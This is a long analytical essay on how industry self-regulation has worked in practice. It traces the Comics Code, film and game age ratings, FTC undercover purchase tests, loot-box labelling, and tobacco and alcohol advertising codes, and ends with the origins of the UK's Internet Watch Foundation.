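Nobody outside Wertham's circle could check his case notes in 1954. When they became available decades later, the library scholar Carol Tilley found that they did not match his book. Tilley (2012), in *Seducing the Innocent*, concluded that he had manipulated and even fabricated evidence. According to the Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry*, he had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other possible causes of their behaviour. In an account for Boing Boing (2013), Tilley said that some of the evidence was unaltered.

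Her finding shows that Wertham's cases are poor evidence of harm, not that horror comics were harmless. Nyberg partly defends Wertham, arguing that his views rested on a serious approach to psychiatry, which he left out of his popular articles in favour of anecdotes.

The publishers had reasons to doubt him even without seeing his notes. Most of the experts the subcommittee consulted thought crime comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent. Murphy said that in nine years as a magistrate he had never heard anyone in a case blame comics for a child's crime. But in a Gallup poll that November, 70 per cent of respondents put some of the blame for teenage crime on comics, and wholesalers had to deal with that opinion whether or not it was right.

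An industry that adopts a code in a panic is therefore likely to respond to the accusation instead of the evidence. That may be reasonable while the evidence is unclear, as the subcommittee argued when it refused to wait for more research, but making the rules permanent is a mistake. The Comics Code set no date for publishers to reconsider it, and they did not revise it substantially for sixteen years.

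The Code also restricted what adults could read more than Wertham had asked. He wanted to stop shops selling comics to children, which would have left publishers free to write for adults. The Code required every approved comic to suit the youngest readers. Wertham called it a publicity stunt and claimed that comics without its seal were safer.

### How comic shops made the seal unnecessary

By 1970 Marvel wanted to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. The association refused permission, but the request led it to review the Code. The revised version, which took effect on 1 February 1971, relaxed the rules on crime and sex and allowed horror stories again, though it still banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. Marvel published the Spider-Man issues without the seal, and the association only reprimanded it and had it promise not to do so again. After the controversy the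 association added a section to the Code on how comics could show drug use.

The system's main weakness was its dependence on newsstand wholesalers. During the 1970s and 1980s, specialist distributors began taking orders from comic shops and supplying them directly. Neither the distributors nor the shops required the seal, so new publishers could sell comics for adults without joining the association. Members also avoided review by creating separate lines for these shops.

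DC, the publisher of Superman, considered dropping the seal in the 1980s because it found the 1971 rules embarrassing. The association kept DC by adopting a looser code in 1989, with a public statement of principles and private detailed guidelines. But general retailers were selling fewer comics each year, so the seal mattered less and less.

In 2001 the Authority refused to approve a violent issue of Marvel's *X-Force*. Marvel left the Code and introduced its own age ratings. DC followed in January 2011, then Archie, the last publisher still using the seal. The association dissolved and gave the rights to the seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, a charity that defends comics against censorship.

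## Why have film and video-game ratings lasted?

When Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001, it switched to age ratings, which the film industry had used since 1968 and American video-game makers since 1994. Ratings have lasted mainly because they restrict producers less than a censorship code does. A studio or game publisher can still sell violent and sexual material to adults, as long as it warns parents and the cinema or shop turns children away.

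### Two rulings and four letters

On 22 April 1968 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about what governments could keep from children. In *Ginsberg v. New York* it upheld a state law against selling minors sexual material that was obscene for them, even if adults could buy it legally. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* it struck down a city ordinance under which a board classified films as unsuitable for people under 16. But the justices objected to the board's vague standards, not to classifying films by age, so a city could try again with clearer standards.

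Film companies now faced the prospect of different age limits in every city. Their Production Code had lost most of its authority, and it was unsuited to age limits because it set one standard for all audiences. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America (the renamed Hays Office), replaced it on 1 November 1968 with four ratings. G was for everyone and M for mature audiences. R admitted children under 16 only with a parent or guardian, and X barred them. The association later raised the age to 17, renamed M as PG, added PG-13, and replaced X with NC-17.

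A panel of parents employed by the association's rating office watches each finished film, discusses it and votes. A producer who dislikes the rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal to a board that includes people from studios and cinema companies. The board needs a two-thirds majority to change a rating, which makes it harder for studios to do one another favours than it was under the producers' juries of the early 1930s.

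The major studios submit all their films for rating. Independent producers can release theirs without one, though many cinemas are reluctant to show unrated films. Ratings affect what appears on screen, since a director who has promised the studio an R may trim scenes to avoid an NC-17. But studios have often sold the longer version on DVD without a rating. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said this practice undermined the rating system and confused parents.

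Cinemas enforce the ratings by checking ages at the box office, though they face no legal penalty for admitting a child to an R-rated film. A teenager can get around the check by buying a ticket for a milder film and switching auditoriums.

### A bill with a way out

At the Senate hearing of December 1993, Joseph Lieberman showed excerpts from two video games. In *Mortal Kombat*, players could kill an opponent by tearing out his heart. In *Night Trap*, they tried to protect young women from hooded men who drained their victims' blood. Education Week (1993) reported that Nintendo had removed some of the violence from its version of *Mortal Kombat* and did not sell *Night Trap*, while Sega sold both. Sega therefore had more to lose from strict rules than Nintendo, the other leading console maker.

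Senator Herbert Kohl told the companies, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will," according to Harmon and Shiver (1993). Lieberman warned them not to use ratings as a "fig leaf". He wanted them to stop making the worst games as well as label them.

In February 1994 the two senators and Byron Dorgan introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (U.S. Senate, 1994). It would have created a five-member federal commission to spend a year helping the industry develop voluntary ratings and then judge whether they were adequate. After that year the commission could have issued its own rules, but only to make companies provide information about violence and sex. It could not have banned a game. The commission would have closed within 90 days of finding the industry's ratings adequate, and by the end of 1996 in any case.

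Companies therefore knew from the bill what would satisfy the senators, how long they had and what would happen if they failed. The threat was also mild. The commission's rules would have resembled the ratings the industry was already planning, so companies lost little by agreeing.

The bill would also have exempted joint work on ratings from antitrust law, which could otherwise have discouraged competitors from writing rules together. But the exemption did not cover agreements that led to a boycott, so it would not have covered Hollywood's 1934 pact to keep films without certificates out of the studios' cinemas.

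A companion bill in the House gained 19 co-sponsors, and ProPublica's *H.R.3785* lists its last major action in May 1994. At a hearing that March, Lieberman promised to "keep your feet to the fire", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and he and Kohl said they would withdraw their plan if game makers policed themselves. The console-game publishers presented their system on 29 July. The senators praised it but were more critical of a rival system for computer games from the Software Publishers Association, according to Supermarket News. Congress never passed the bill.

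### What the game raters see

Before releasing a game, a publisher sends the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) a description of its content and a recording of the most extreme scenes. Raters watch the recording and recommend an age category and short content descriptions, such as "blood" or "strong language". The publisher can accept the rating, appeal, or change the game and resubmit it. The main categories run from E (everyone) through T (teenagers) and M (17 and older) to AO (adults only).

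Raters do not play the whole game before rating it, because that could take dozens of hours, so they rely on publishers for information about its content. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2007) warned that this reliance could cause raters to overlook relevant content.

The ESRB can fine publishers that mislabel or wrongly advertise their games, but publishers have more to fear from losing access to the market. Console makers require a rating, and most large retailers refuse to stock unrated games. Many also refuse AO games. The recommended ages for M and AO differ by only a year, but a publisher can lose most of its customers if its game is rated AO.

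*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* showed both the system's weakness and its power. Its developer, Rockstar Games, had disabled some sexual scenes but left them on the disc, and in 2005 players found a way to unlock them with a modification. In July the ESRB changed the game's rating from M (Mature) to AO (Adults Only). Large retailers stopped selling it, and Rockstar produced a new version without the scenes, which received an M rating. The ESRB also began requiring publishers to disclose any locked content on the disc.

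Retailers had enforced the new rating quickly, but outsiders had discovered that the old one was wrong. Some members of Congress saw this as a reason to supervise the ESRB. Game Developer describes a bill that would have ordered the FTC to investigate the ESRB's ratings and punished shops for selling M or AO games to minors. The penalty for each repeat offence would have been $5,000 or 500 hours of community service.

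### One test for cinemas, games, DVDs and music

In June 1999 President Bill Clinton asked the FTC to study how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. The FTC published its findings in *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000), and its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, said companies "routinely undercut their own rating restrictions" by aiming advertisements at children. The agency still recommended no new law. In 2001 Lieberman and Kohl proposed letting the FTC fine companies that labelled a work as adult but marketed it to children, according to Game Developer's *Congressmen Introduce Entertainment Marketing Bill* (2001). Because the penalty depended on a voluntary label, a company could have escaped it by not labelling the work.

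The FTC also sent teenagers to try to buy the products. Its *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey* describes the first round. Between May and July 2000, a contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds in 46 states and the District of Columbia and arranged 1,158 visits. Each teenager tried to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, an M-rated game and a music CD with a "parental advisory" label. Parents drove them there but stayed out of the transaction. The teenagers recorded whether anyone asked their age, and had to send in a receipt if they succeeded.

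The FTC repeated the test seven times, adding DVDs in 2003. The table gives the percentage of attempts that cinemas and shops refused. The 2008 DVD figure combines the results for individual chains.

| Round | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Labelled music CDs | M-rated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54 | – | 15 | 16 |
| 2001 | 52 | – | 10 | 22 |
| 2003 | 64 | 19 | 17 | 31 |
| 2005–06 | 61 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
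| 2008 | 65 | 53 | 44 | 80 |
| 2009 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 80 |
| 2010–11 | 67 | 62 | 36 | 87 |
| 2012 | 76 | 70 | 53 | 87 |

Few self-regulated industries have been put through the same outside test repeatedly for so long. At first, shops refused to sell games and music at almost the same rate. Twelve years later, they refused 87 per cent of attempts to buy games but only 53 per cent of attempts to buy CDs. Both industries use voluntary labels, so having a label cannot explain the difference.

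The kind of shop cannot explain the difference either, because individual chains refused teenagers more often for games than for DVDs. The FTC's *Undercover Shoppers Find It Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games* (2008) reports that Best Buy refused 80 per cent of the teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, 47 per cent of those who tried to buy a CD and 38 per cent of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to about half of those who asked.

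Game retailers had procedures that made it routine to refuse sales to children. According to FTC (2009), all eight retailers it examined had a policy against selling M-rated games to children under 17, and seven had tills that prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Most also belonged to an ESRB council that sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year. The warning label on music, by contrast, carries no age limit, and record companies decide for themselves which albums need it. Kmart and Borders had policies against selling labelled CDs to children, but in 2009 teenagers bought them there as easily as anywhere else, so a written policy achieved little without a reminder at the till.

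Legal pressure may have encouraged game retailers to install those tills. Their refusal rate rose most between 2003 and 2008, when several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors and the San Andreas scandal broke. Federal courts blocked such laws in Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana, so retailers were not simply obeying them. But each lawsuit gave the industry another reason to show that voluntary enforcement worked. The music industry faced no comparable series of laws. The timing is consistent with the legal threat having an effect, but it does not separate the effect of the laws from that of the public anger that produced them.

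The FTC published results for each chain, which may have helped too. Toys "R" Us sold games to 44 per cent of the teenagers in 2009, by far the worst result among major game retailers. In the next round, reported in FTC (2011), it sold them to 10 per cent. The chain may have responded to the bad publicity, but the FTC visited it only 31 times in the later round, and an unusually bad result often improves by chance.

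The surveys cover sales at the counter, and the record on advertising was weaker. In 2007 the FTC found that publishers had advertised 16 of 20 M-rated games on websites where the advertisements appeared to break the industry's limit. That limit was already generous, barring such advertisements only where people under 17 made up at least 45 per cent of the audience. By 2009 compliance was high, but the rules still let publishers advertise these games on many programmes and sites popular with children.

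### After the Supreme Court removed the threat

In 2005, California passed a law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, required an "18" label on the packaging and set fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued before the law could take effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* on 27 June 2011.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, held that games are speech, like books and films, and that the exception in *Ginsberg* covered only sexual material. He argued that the United States had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, citing Hansel and Gretel, who bake their captor in an oven. California therefore had to show that its law was necessary to serve a compelling interest. Its studies found at most a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, about as large as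 those from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the state had not restricted.

Scalia also used the FTC's findings against the state. Ratings and retailers' policies already did much to keep violent games from unaccompanied children, and he thought that closing the "remaining modest gap" could not justify restricting speech. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that a fifth of teenagers could still buy M-rated games. Scalia replied that about 18 per cent of retailers sold alcohol to minors, though that had long been illegal. The two figures come from different studies, but they suggest that voluntary enforcement of game ratings was nearly as effective as a legal ban.

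The industry's good record thus helped it in court as well as in Congress. But Scalia considered the law's failure to cover other violent media enough on its own to defeat it, so a similar ban would probably have failed even if retailers had stopped checking ages the next day.

Two justices, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, agreed only that California's law was too imprecise, and Alito wanted to leave legislators more room to respond to new technology. Legislators could also still regulate sexual content under *Ginsberg*. But the main legislative threat behind game ratings since the 1990s, a penalty for selling violent games to children, had largely disappeared.

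Retailers kept checking after the ruling. In the FTC's last round of test purchases, between April and June 2012, they refused 87 per cent of attempts to buy games, the same share as before. Cinemas, DVD sellers and music shops all improved. This is good evidence against an immediate collapse, but the round took place less than a year after the ruling and cannot show what happened later.

Ratings were useful to the industry even without the threat of legislation. By 2006 nearly nine in ten parents knew of the ESRB's system, up from 61 per cent in 2000, and more than seven in ten used it when their child wanted to play a game for the first time. The retailers' trade body, the Entertainment Merchants Association, called enforcing ratings good business in its statement *FTC Survey*. Shops had already paid for the tills they used to enforce ratings, and a retailer that stopped using them risked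 angering parents for a few extra sales. Publishers also had little to gain from leaving. M-rated games made up only 16 per cent of games sold in 2008 but included four of the ten best-selling console games, so the rating did not stop a violent game from succeeding.

### Loot boxes and missing labels

A rating system faces a harder test when a warning could discourage the purchases that make a game profitable, as with loot boxes. Players buy these without knowing which items they will get, which is why critics compare loot boxes to gambling. In 2020 the ESRB and PEGI, which rates games for most of Europe, introduced a label reading "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The International Age Rating Coalition, which rates games for online stores using developers' answers to a questionnaire, adopted it too.

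*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) tested in two ways whether games with loot boxes were labelled correctly. It first compared the decisions of the ESRB and PEGI, and found that only one of them had labelled 60.6 per cent of the games that either had labelled. The two bodies used essentially identical criteria, so at least one of them had probably made a mistake in many of these cases. The paper then checked 100 games on the Google Play Store known to contain loot boxes, and found that 71 had no label.

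One of the main reasons for the second figure, according to *Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers for labels on games* (2023), was that the label did not apply retroactively, so many older games never needed one. The figure therefore does not mean that 71 developers broke the rules. But a parent looking at the store would not know which games were exempt, and could easily take a missing label to mean that a game had no loot boxes.

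Later studies suggest the problem went beyond Google. *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* found unsatisfactory compliance on the Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft stores. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Lund's study of compliance on Apple's App Store, advised governments against relying on self-regulation and called for stricter laws.

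App stores have different incentives from shops. A shop that refuses to sell a teenager an M-rated game loses one sale, while an app store that takes a commission on in-game purchases can earn money from every loot box. Online stores also carry far more games than a shop, and no cashier sees the customer. As early as 2009, the FTC found that the ESRB had not rated most mobile games and that six retailers' websites let customers buy M-rated games with gift cards, which children could buy with cash.

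PEGI tightened its rules in 2026. Since June, newly submitted games with loot boxes have been rated at least 16; before, they might have carried only a label. Games with time-limited offers start at 12, or at 7 if the game blocks spending until a parent allows it, according to Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* (2026). A game that lets strangers communicate without any way to block or report them gets an 18. By contrast, the label the ESRB introduced in 2020 appears beside the age rating and does not raise it.

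A change in German law led to PEGI's decision. Germany updated its Youth Protection Act, and its rating body, USK, adopted similar criteria in 2023. Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026) reports that about one in three affected games then received a higher rating. PEGI said it wanted to align its standards with USK's.

The new rules could be expensive for some of the largest publishers. The current *EA Sports FC* football game has a PEGI rating of 3, and the next would get a 16 unless EA removed the loot boxes. Video Games Chronicle's *All games with loot boxes in them will be rated minimum PEGI* (2026) calls their removal very unlikely because they bring in so much money. Games that PEGI rated before June keep their old ratings, so for years parents will find similar games with loot boxes rated 3 and 16 in the same store.

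## Did tobacco and alcohol advertising codes restrain advertising?

American cigarette and alcohol companies followed many of the specific rules in their advertising codes, but both industries still reached many young people. Cigarette makers reworded slogans and stopped using endorsements by young people's heroes, but kept most of their campaigns. Alcohol companies eventually placed more than nine in ten advertisements where their codes allowed, but people under 21 still saw their online advertisements about 1.8 billion times in six months of 2011.

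### The warning cigarette makers wanted to avoid

On 11 January 1964 a committee under the US Surgeon General reported that smoking contributed substantially to deaths from lung cancer and other diseases. A week later the FTC proposed a rule requiring a strong health warning on every cigarette packet and in every advertisement. It also proposed limits on health claims and suggested that the industry write its own code on advertising that appealed to young people.

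*Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the code, describes the industry's two-part defence. At hearings in March, the industry's lawyers argued that only Congress could impose such rules, and told the FTC that the companies had been working on a code for some time. Nine manufacturers announced the code that spring. The companies objected less to a warning on the packet than to one in their advertisements. Bowman Gray, the chairman of R. J. Reynolds, said that warning people against a product would defeat the purpose of advertising it.

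Fear of the government is a likelier reason for the code than lost sales, which do not fully explain it. Cigarette shipments fell to 29 billion in February, but TIME's *Tobacco* reported 44 billion in April, almost 5 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies had begun work on the code before sales recovered, but they still went through with it afterwards.

### How Robert Meyner edited cigarette advertisements

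The code barred cigarette advertising from comics, college newspapers and programmes aimed mainly at people under 21. Smokers in advertisements had to be and look at least 25, and they could not be well-known athletes. Companies could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. A health claim needed sound scientific evidence or, in some cases, a disclaimer.

The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce these rules. Neither he nor his staff could have a financial interest in the tobacco business. Companies had to submit all advertisements to him before using them, and he could veto any of them. He could also fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation and publicize the violation. Formally, he had more power than most of the administrators in these cases.

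Meyner's office reviewed 30 to 40 items a day. By December 1964 he had reportedly required changes in most of the advertisements for more than 150 brands. The code took full effect on 1 January 1965, and Pontius compared advertisements from before and after that date. Newport's jingle changed from "smokes fresher" to "tastes fresher". A Camel commercial had shown men enjoying a cigarette after flying through a hurricane. The new version kept the pictures, but the announcer described the flight as a routine day at the office. Advertisements for Pall Mall and Chesterfield did not change.

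Advertisements used older models and made fewer of the most blatant health claims, but Pontius thought the changes were too subtle for an ordinary reader or viewer to notice. His examples support this, though he relied on his own judgement and did not test how readers responded. Meyner objected to particular words but not to the pictures that linked smoking with adventure. He also let manufacturers decide whether a television programme appealed to people under 21, and did not check who was watching.

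It is unclear whether Meyner ever fined a company. Since he approved advertisements in advance, a company was most likely to be fined for running one he had not approved. A company that disliked his decisions could resign from the code, as P. Lorillard did in March 1966.

Lorillard resigned during a dispute between companies and officials over tar, on which the government had changed its position several times. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) describes a voluntary ban on tar and nicotine claims dating from 1960. American Tobacco later printed the figures on packets of its Carlton brand, but removed them in December 1964 to comply with Meyner's reading of the code. In March 1966 the FTC announced that it would allow factual figures. Meyner would not accept the change, and within days the trade press reported that Lorillard had left the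 code and was preparing to advertise its figures. By May, American Tobacco had put the figures back on Carlton packets.

So the code had kept smokers from seeing information that the FTC now wanted them to have. The figures later proved a poor guide to risk, because people who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply, but that was not why Meyner had rejected the figures.

### A weak law, then a broadcast ban

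The FTC went ahead with its rule despite the code. In June 1964 it ordered cigarette companies to put warnings on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. Senator Maurine Neuberger, a leading critic of the industry, told a House committee that the code had eliminated some gross practices, but that companies would never volunteer a warning in their advertisements. The committee's chairman, Oren Harris, asked the FTC to wait until Congress could legislate, and the agency postponed the January deadline.

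Congress then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required packets to carry a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The Act also barred the FTC and the states from requiring any health statement in cigarette advertising until July 1969. This spared the companies the warning they feared most, one in their advertisements, and protected them from stricter state laws.

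In the economic models, firms accept a code to avoid a likely law, but the cigarette makers offered a code and also got a favourable law. The code gave sympathetic legislators an example of good behaviour to cite, and even some of the industry's critics praised it. But politicians from tobacco states had opposed the FTC's rule from the start, and some officials doubted the agency had authority to issue it, so Congress might have passed a similar law without the code.

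John Banzhaf, a lawyer, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about a New York television station. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give time to the case against smoking, so cigarette makers' own commercials now obliged stations to broadcast anti-smoking messages.

The 1965 Act's protection for advertising expired in July 1969. That month Joseph Cullman, speaking for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that companies were willing to end all radio and television advertising by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. Congress made the change compulsory with a ban that President Richard Nixon signed on 1 April 1970 and that took effect on 2 January 1971.

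EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* reports that cigarette sales rose at first after the ban on television commercials. Stations no longer had to balance those commercials with anti-smoking messages, so most of the messages disappeared too. The law took every company off television at once, so none had to fear that a competitor would stay, and they could all still advertise elsewhere.

Even binding restrictions on a few kinds of advertising can shift spending to other kinds. In 1998 the major tobacco companies signed a settlement with the states that limited some of their marketing. The next year their spending on advertising and promotion rose by 22.3 per cent to $8.24 billion, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares tobacco marketing in several countries. Spending on newspaper advertisements rose by 73 per cent.

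### What became of the cigarette code

*The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) reviewed cigarette advertising since 1964 and concluded that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions. The industry quietly dismantled Meyner's enforcement system soon after adopting it, and left enforcement out of a revised code in 1990. Throughout this period, the industry cited the code as evidence that local, state and federal regulators did not need to intervene.

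A narrower voluntary agreement on cigarette advertising was easier to check. In 1970 the FTC proposed to require tar and nicotine figures in advertisements. The National Cancer Institute reports that the agency suspended the proposal indefinitely after eight manufacturers agreed to publish the FTC's test results in their advertisements. This agreement also forestalled a rule, but outsiders could readily see whether an advertisement contained the right figures.

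Internal documents from other countries help explain why the industry liked codes. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* reports that in 2000, when Lebanon was considering an advertising ban, industry representatives proposed to choose some practices they could give up and write these concessions into their voluntary code. They hoped this would "put the matter to bed" for many years.

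In India, the tobacco industry promoted a code before the Health Ministry introduced an advertising bill in December 1994. The industry rejected an alternative from the country's advertising standards council that would have banned celebrity testimonials, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*. These actions are consistent with how the industry used its code in the United States, but they don't prove what American executives intended thirty years earlier.

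### How distillers stayed off television until 1996

American distillers kept liquor advertising off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, though no statute required it. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and members of Congress kept introducing bills to ban alcohol advertising from the air, so the distillers had reason to restrict themselves. Compliance was also easy to check, since anyone could hear or see a liquor commercial. As long as all the large distillers stayed off the air, none lost customers to another's commercials.

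The distillers' agreement not to advertise on television did not cover brewers and winemakers, who competed with them and advertised there throughout. Liquor sales declined from the early 1980s, which made the ban look increasingly expensive. In June 1996 Seagram advertised whisky on a Texas television station, and that November the distillers' trade association dropped the ban for all its members.

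President Bill Clinton criticised the decision, and the FCC's chairman wanted an inquiry, but neither Congress nor the FCC stopped the advertisements. Cable channels and local stations began to accept them, while the national broadcast networks continued to refuse. NBC agreed to take liquor advertisements in December 2001, then abandoned the plan the following March after objections from legislators and health groups. The networks kept most liquor commercials off their programmes for years after the distillers gave up the code's ban. They had plenty of other advertisers, and angering Congress was a risk for companies whose stations needed federal licences.

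### How many minors can a compliant advertisement reach?

The beer, wine and liquor associations each have an advertising code. The main measurable rule in these codes allows a company to advertise in a programme or publication only if a minimum share of the audience is of legal drinking age, which is 21. The minimum was once 50 per cent. FTC (1999) urged the industry to tighten this standard and let outsiders review compliance. The associations raised the minimum to 70 per cent from 2004. In May 2011 they raised it to 71.6 per cent for new advertising purchases, to match the share of Americans who were 21 or older in the 2010 census.

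The table applies each minimum to an audience of one million.

| Minimum share aged 21 or older | When it applied | Most under-21s a compliant advertisement could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Until 2003 | 500,000 |
| 70% | From 2004 | 300,000 |
| 71.6% | From May 2011, for new purchases | 284,000 |

The rule limits the proportion of minors in the audience, not their number. Suppose a football match has 20 million viewers, and 15 per cent of them are under 21. A beer commercial during the match would reach three million minors and easily comply. If a local radio show has 10,000 listeners and 40 per cent are under 21, a commercial on the show would reach 4,000 minors but break the code. A brewer that moved its advertising from the radio show to the match would then comply with the code while reaching 750 times as many minors.

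Matching the minimum to the census also makes the rule weaker than it looks. The 28.4 per cent of Americans under 21 include babies and small children, who do not read magazines. Some of the audience research that companies use for large magazines counts only readers aged 12 and over. About 15 per cent of Americans aged 12 and over were under 21 in 2010, so a magazine could have nearly twice the expected share of readers under 21 and still meet the minimum.

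Raising the minimum from 70 to 71.6 per cent made little difference. The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) calculated that if the new minimum had applied in early 2011, companies would have had to move about 1.7 per cent of their advertisements.

### The same figures show high compliance and heavy exposure

The FTC has the best data on compliance because it can order companies to hand over their records. For its 2014 report, it required 14 major alcohol companies to list every advertisement they had placed on television and radio, in print and online from January to June 2011, with the number of people above and below 21 in each audience. It then checked these placements against the 70 per cent minimum in force when the period began.

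| Period studied | Minimum share aged 21 or older | Placements that complied |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 50% | 99% |
| January–June 2005 | 70% | 92.5% |
| January–June 2011 | 70% | 93.1% |

The FTC's 1999 report had found poor compliance even with the 50 per cent rule, so companies improved. Most of the remaining failures involved radio and other media with small audiences, whose make-up is hard to predict from past surveys. In 2011, 97.3 per cent of impressions (an impression is one person seeing or hearing an advertisement once) came from placements that complied.

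Yet the FTC's figures imply that minors saw alcohol advertisements about 1.8 billion times in those six months on websites that did not check visitors' ages. Advertisements on those sites produced about 11.5 billion impressions, and 15.5 per cent of the audience was under 21. Advertisements that broke the rule produced only 1.3 per cent of the impressions, or about 150 million. Even if minors had accounted for all of those, they would still have seen compliant advertisements more than 1.6 billion times.

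The industry and public-health researchers reach opposite conclusions largely because they rely on different measures. The Beer Institute, the brewers' association, welcomed an FTC report as support for self-regulation, but the FTC had mainly measured whether companies kept their promise about audience shares. *Industry Self-Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) systematically reviewed 96 publications to examine how much alcohol marketing young people encountered and what it contained. It found that young people's exposure had increased over time even as companies complied more closely with the audience limits.

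The industry can fairly reply that under-21s made up 14.6 per cent of its total measured audience in 2011, about half their share of the population. In 2003 the FTC found no evidence that makers of sweet, flavoured malt drinks were targeting minors, though it warned that the 50 per cent rule let the drinks' advertisements reach many minors. Companies can avoid targeting teenagers and still reach millions of them through programmes with a general audience. If a code is supposed to limit young people's exposure, it should be based on the number of minors an advertisement reaches, as the FTC's data would allow.

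### Who decides whether an advertisement breaks the rules?

Audience shares can be measured, but the codes also forbid advertisements that encourage excessive drinking or link alcohol with social success, and these rules require judgement. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a systematic review, describes a study in which Noel and Babor checked alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements against the industry's guidelines. They found that 82 per cent broke at least one guideline. The sample was small, and a company might dispute the researchers' reading of a phrase like "social success", but a few borderline cases are unlikely to explain so high a figure.

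The industry's own boards see far fewer problems because they wait for complaints. Between 2009 and 2012, the distillers' board, made up of senior executives from member companies, considered 20 complaints. Eight concerned members. The board found violations in three of those, and the members agreed to act on all three decisions. It persuaded nine in ten of the non-members it ruled against to respond. Over the same period, the wine association received no complaints, and only one complaint about beer reached the brewers' outside reviewers, who rejected it.

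A low number of complaints therefore does not show that there were few violations. To complain, a viewer has to know that the code exists, identify the relevant rule and find the right association. Competitors are better placed to notice violations, but the brewers' system did not accept complaints from them, and the FTC asked the brewers to start accepting them. *Harmful Marketing* argues that companies often disregard the codes because there is no independent oversight. This claim is too strong for the rules on audience shares, since the FTC has checked those shares using records it compelled companies to produce, but it fits the rules on content better.

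The Portman Group, which British drinks companies founded in 1989, has a stronger sanction than American trade associations, whose members mainly risk bad publicity for ignoring them. In 1996, amid public alarm that sweet "alcopops" appealed to children, it introduced a code on how producers name, package and promote their drinks. Anyone can complain, and an independent panel decides. If the panel finds a violation, the group can ask retailers to stop ordering the drink until the producer changes it, so a producer that ignores the panel could lose sales.

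The Portman Group still depends heavily on complaints, so a drink may be on sale for months before the panel considers it. The group also has a smaller task than the American associations because it does not police television commercials. Britain has a co-regulatory system for these, in which the Advertising Standards Authority handles complaints and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can punish broadcasters.

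### Online marketing and the missing evidence on drinking

Alcohol companies spent 7.9 per cent of their marketing budgets on online and digital advertising in 2011, four times the share in 2005. Their own websites rely on age gates, which ask visitors for a date of birth or for confirmation that they are 21. One company told the FTC that its gate turned away about 38 per cent of visitors, and another that 33 per cent did not get past the gate on a mobile page. Neither figure measures how many minors got in by lying, and in surveys as many as half of teenagers admit they have lied about their age online. The FTC nevertheless opposed making every visitor prove their age through an outside service, because adults would have to give up personal information to look at advertisements.

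Young people who see more digital alcohol marketing are more likely to drink. *Association between exposure to digital alcohol marketing and alcohol use*, a meta-analysis from 2025, linked exposure to recent drinking, binge drinking and, among people who had never drunk, openness to starting. The association with recent drinking was stronger for adolescents than for adults, and stronger for social media than for other websites. But social-media companies choose what to show people partly based on their past behaviour, so a teenager who already drinks may see more alcohol advertisements. We therefore cannot tell from the association how much of the drinking the advertisements caused.

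Researchers know even less about whether the codes reduce drinking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a 2025 review of reviews, found only two that addressed self-regulation and rated both at high risk of bias. One found no evidence for or against it. The other concluded from a single study that codes failed to prevent marketing that could affect young people, but the 2025 review judged that this evidence did not support the conclusion.

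By contrast, *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations* (2015) found strong evidence against the industry's claim that self-regulation works better than formal rules. The review could use evidence about young people's exposure to advertising and weaknesses in the codes, which is much easier to collect than evidence about the codes' effect on drinking. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without a code, which is hard in the United States because the codes apply nationwide.

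## How did police pressure lead to the UK's Internet Watch Foundation?

British internet providers created the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in 1996 after the police threatened to prosecute them for carrying images of child sexual abuse. The IWF is a charity that identifies these images and gets companies to remove or block them. The providers were at risk under existing laws, whereas cigarette makers and distillers had adopted their codes to head off new rules.

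### A letter about 133 newsgroups

In the mid-1990s many people exchanged pictures through Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards called newsgroups. Internet providers kept copies of the posts on their own computers for customers to read, and some posts contained indecent photographs of children. The Protection of Children Act 1978 had made it a crime to distribute such photographs, and possessing them became a crime in 1988, so a provider might break the law just by running an ordinary service.

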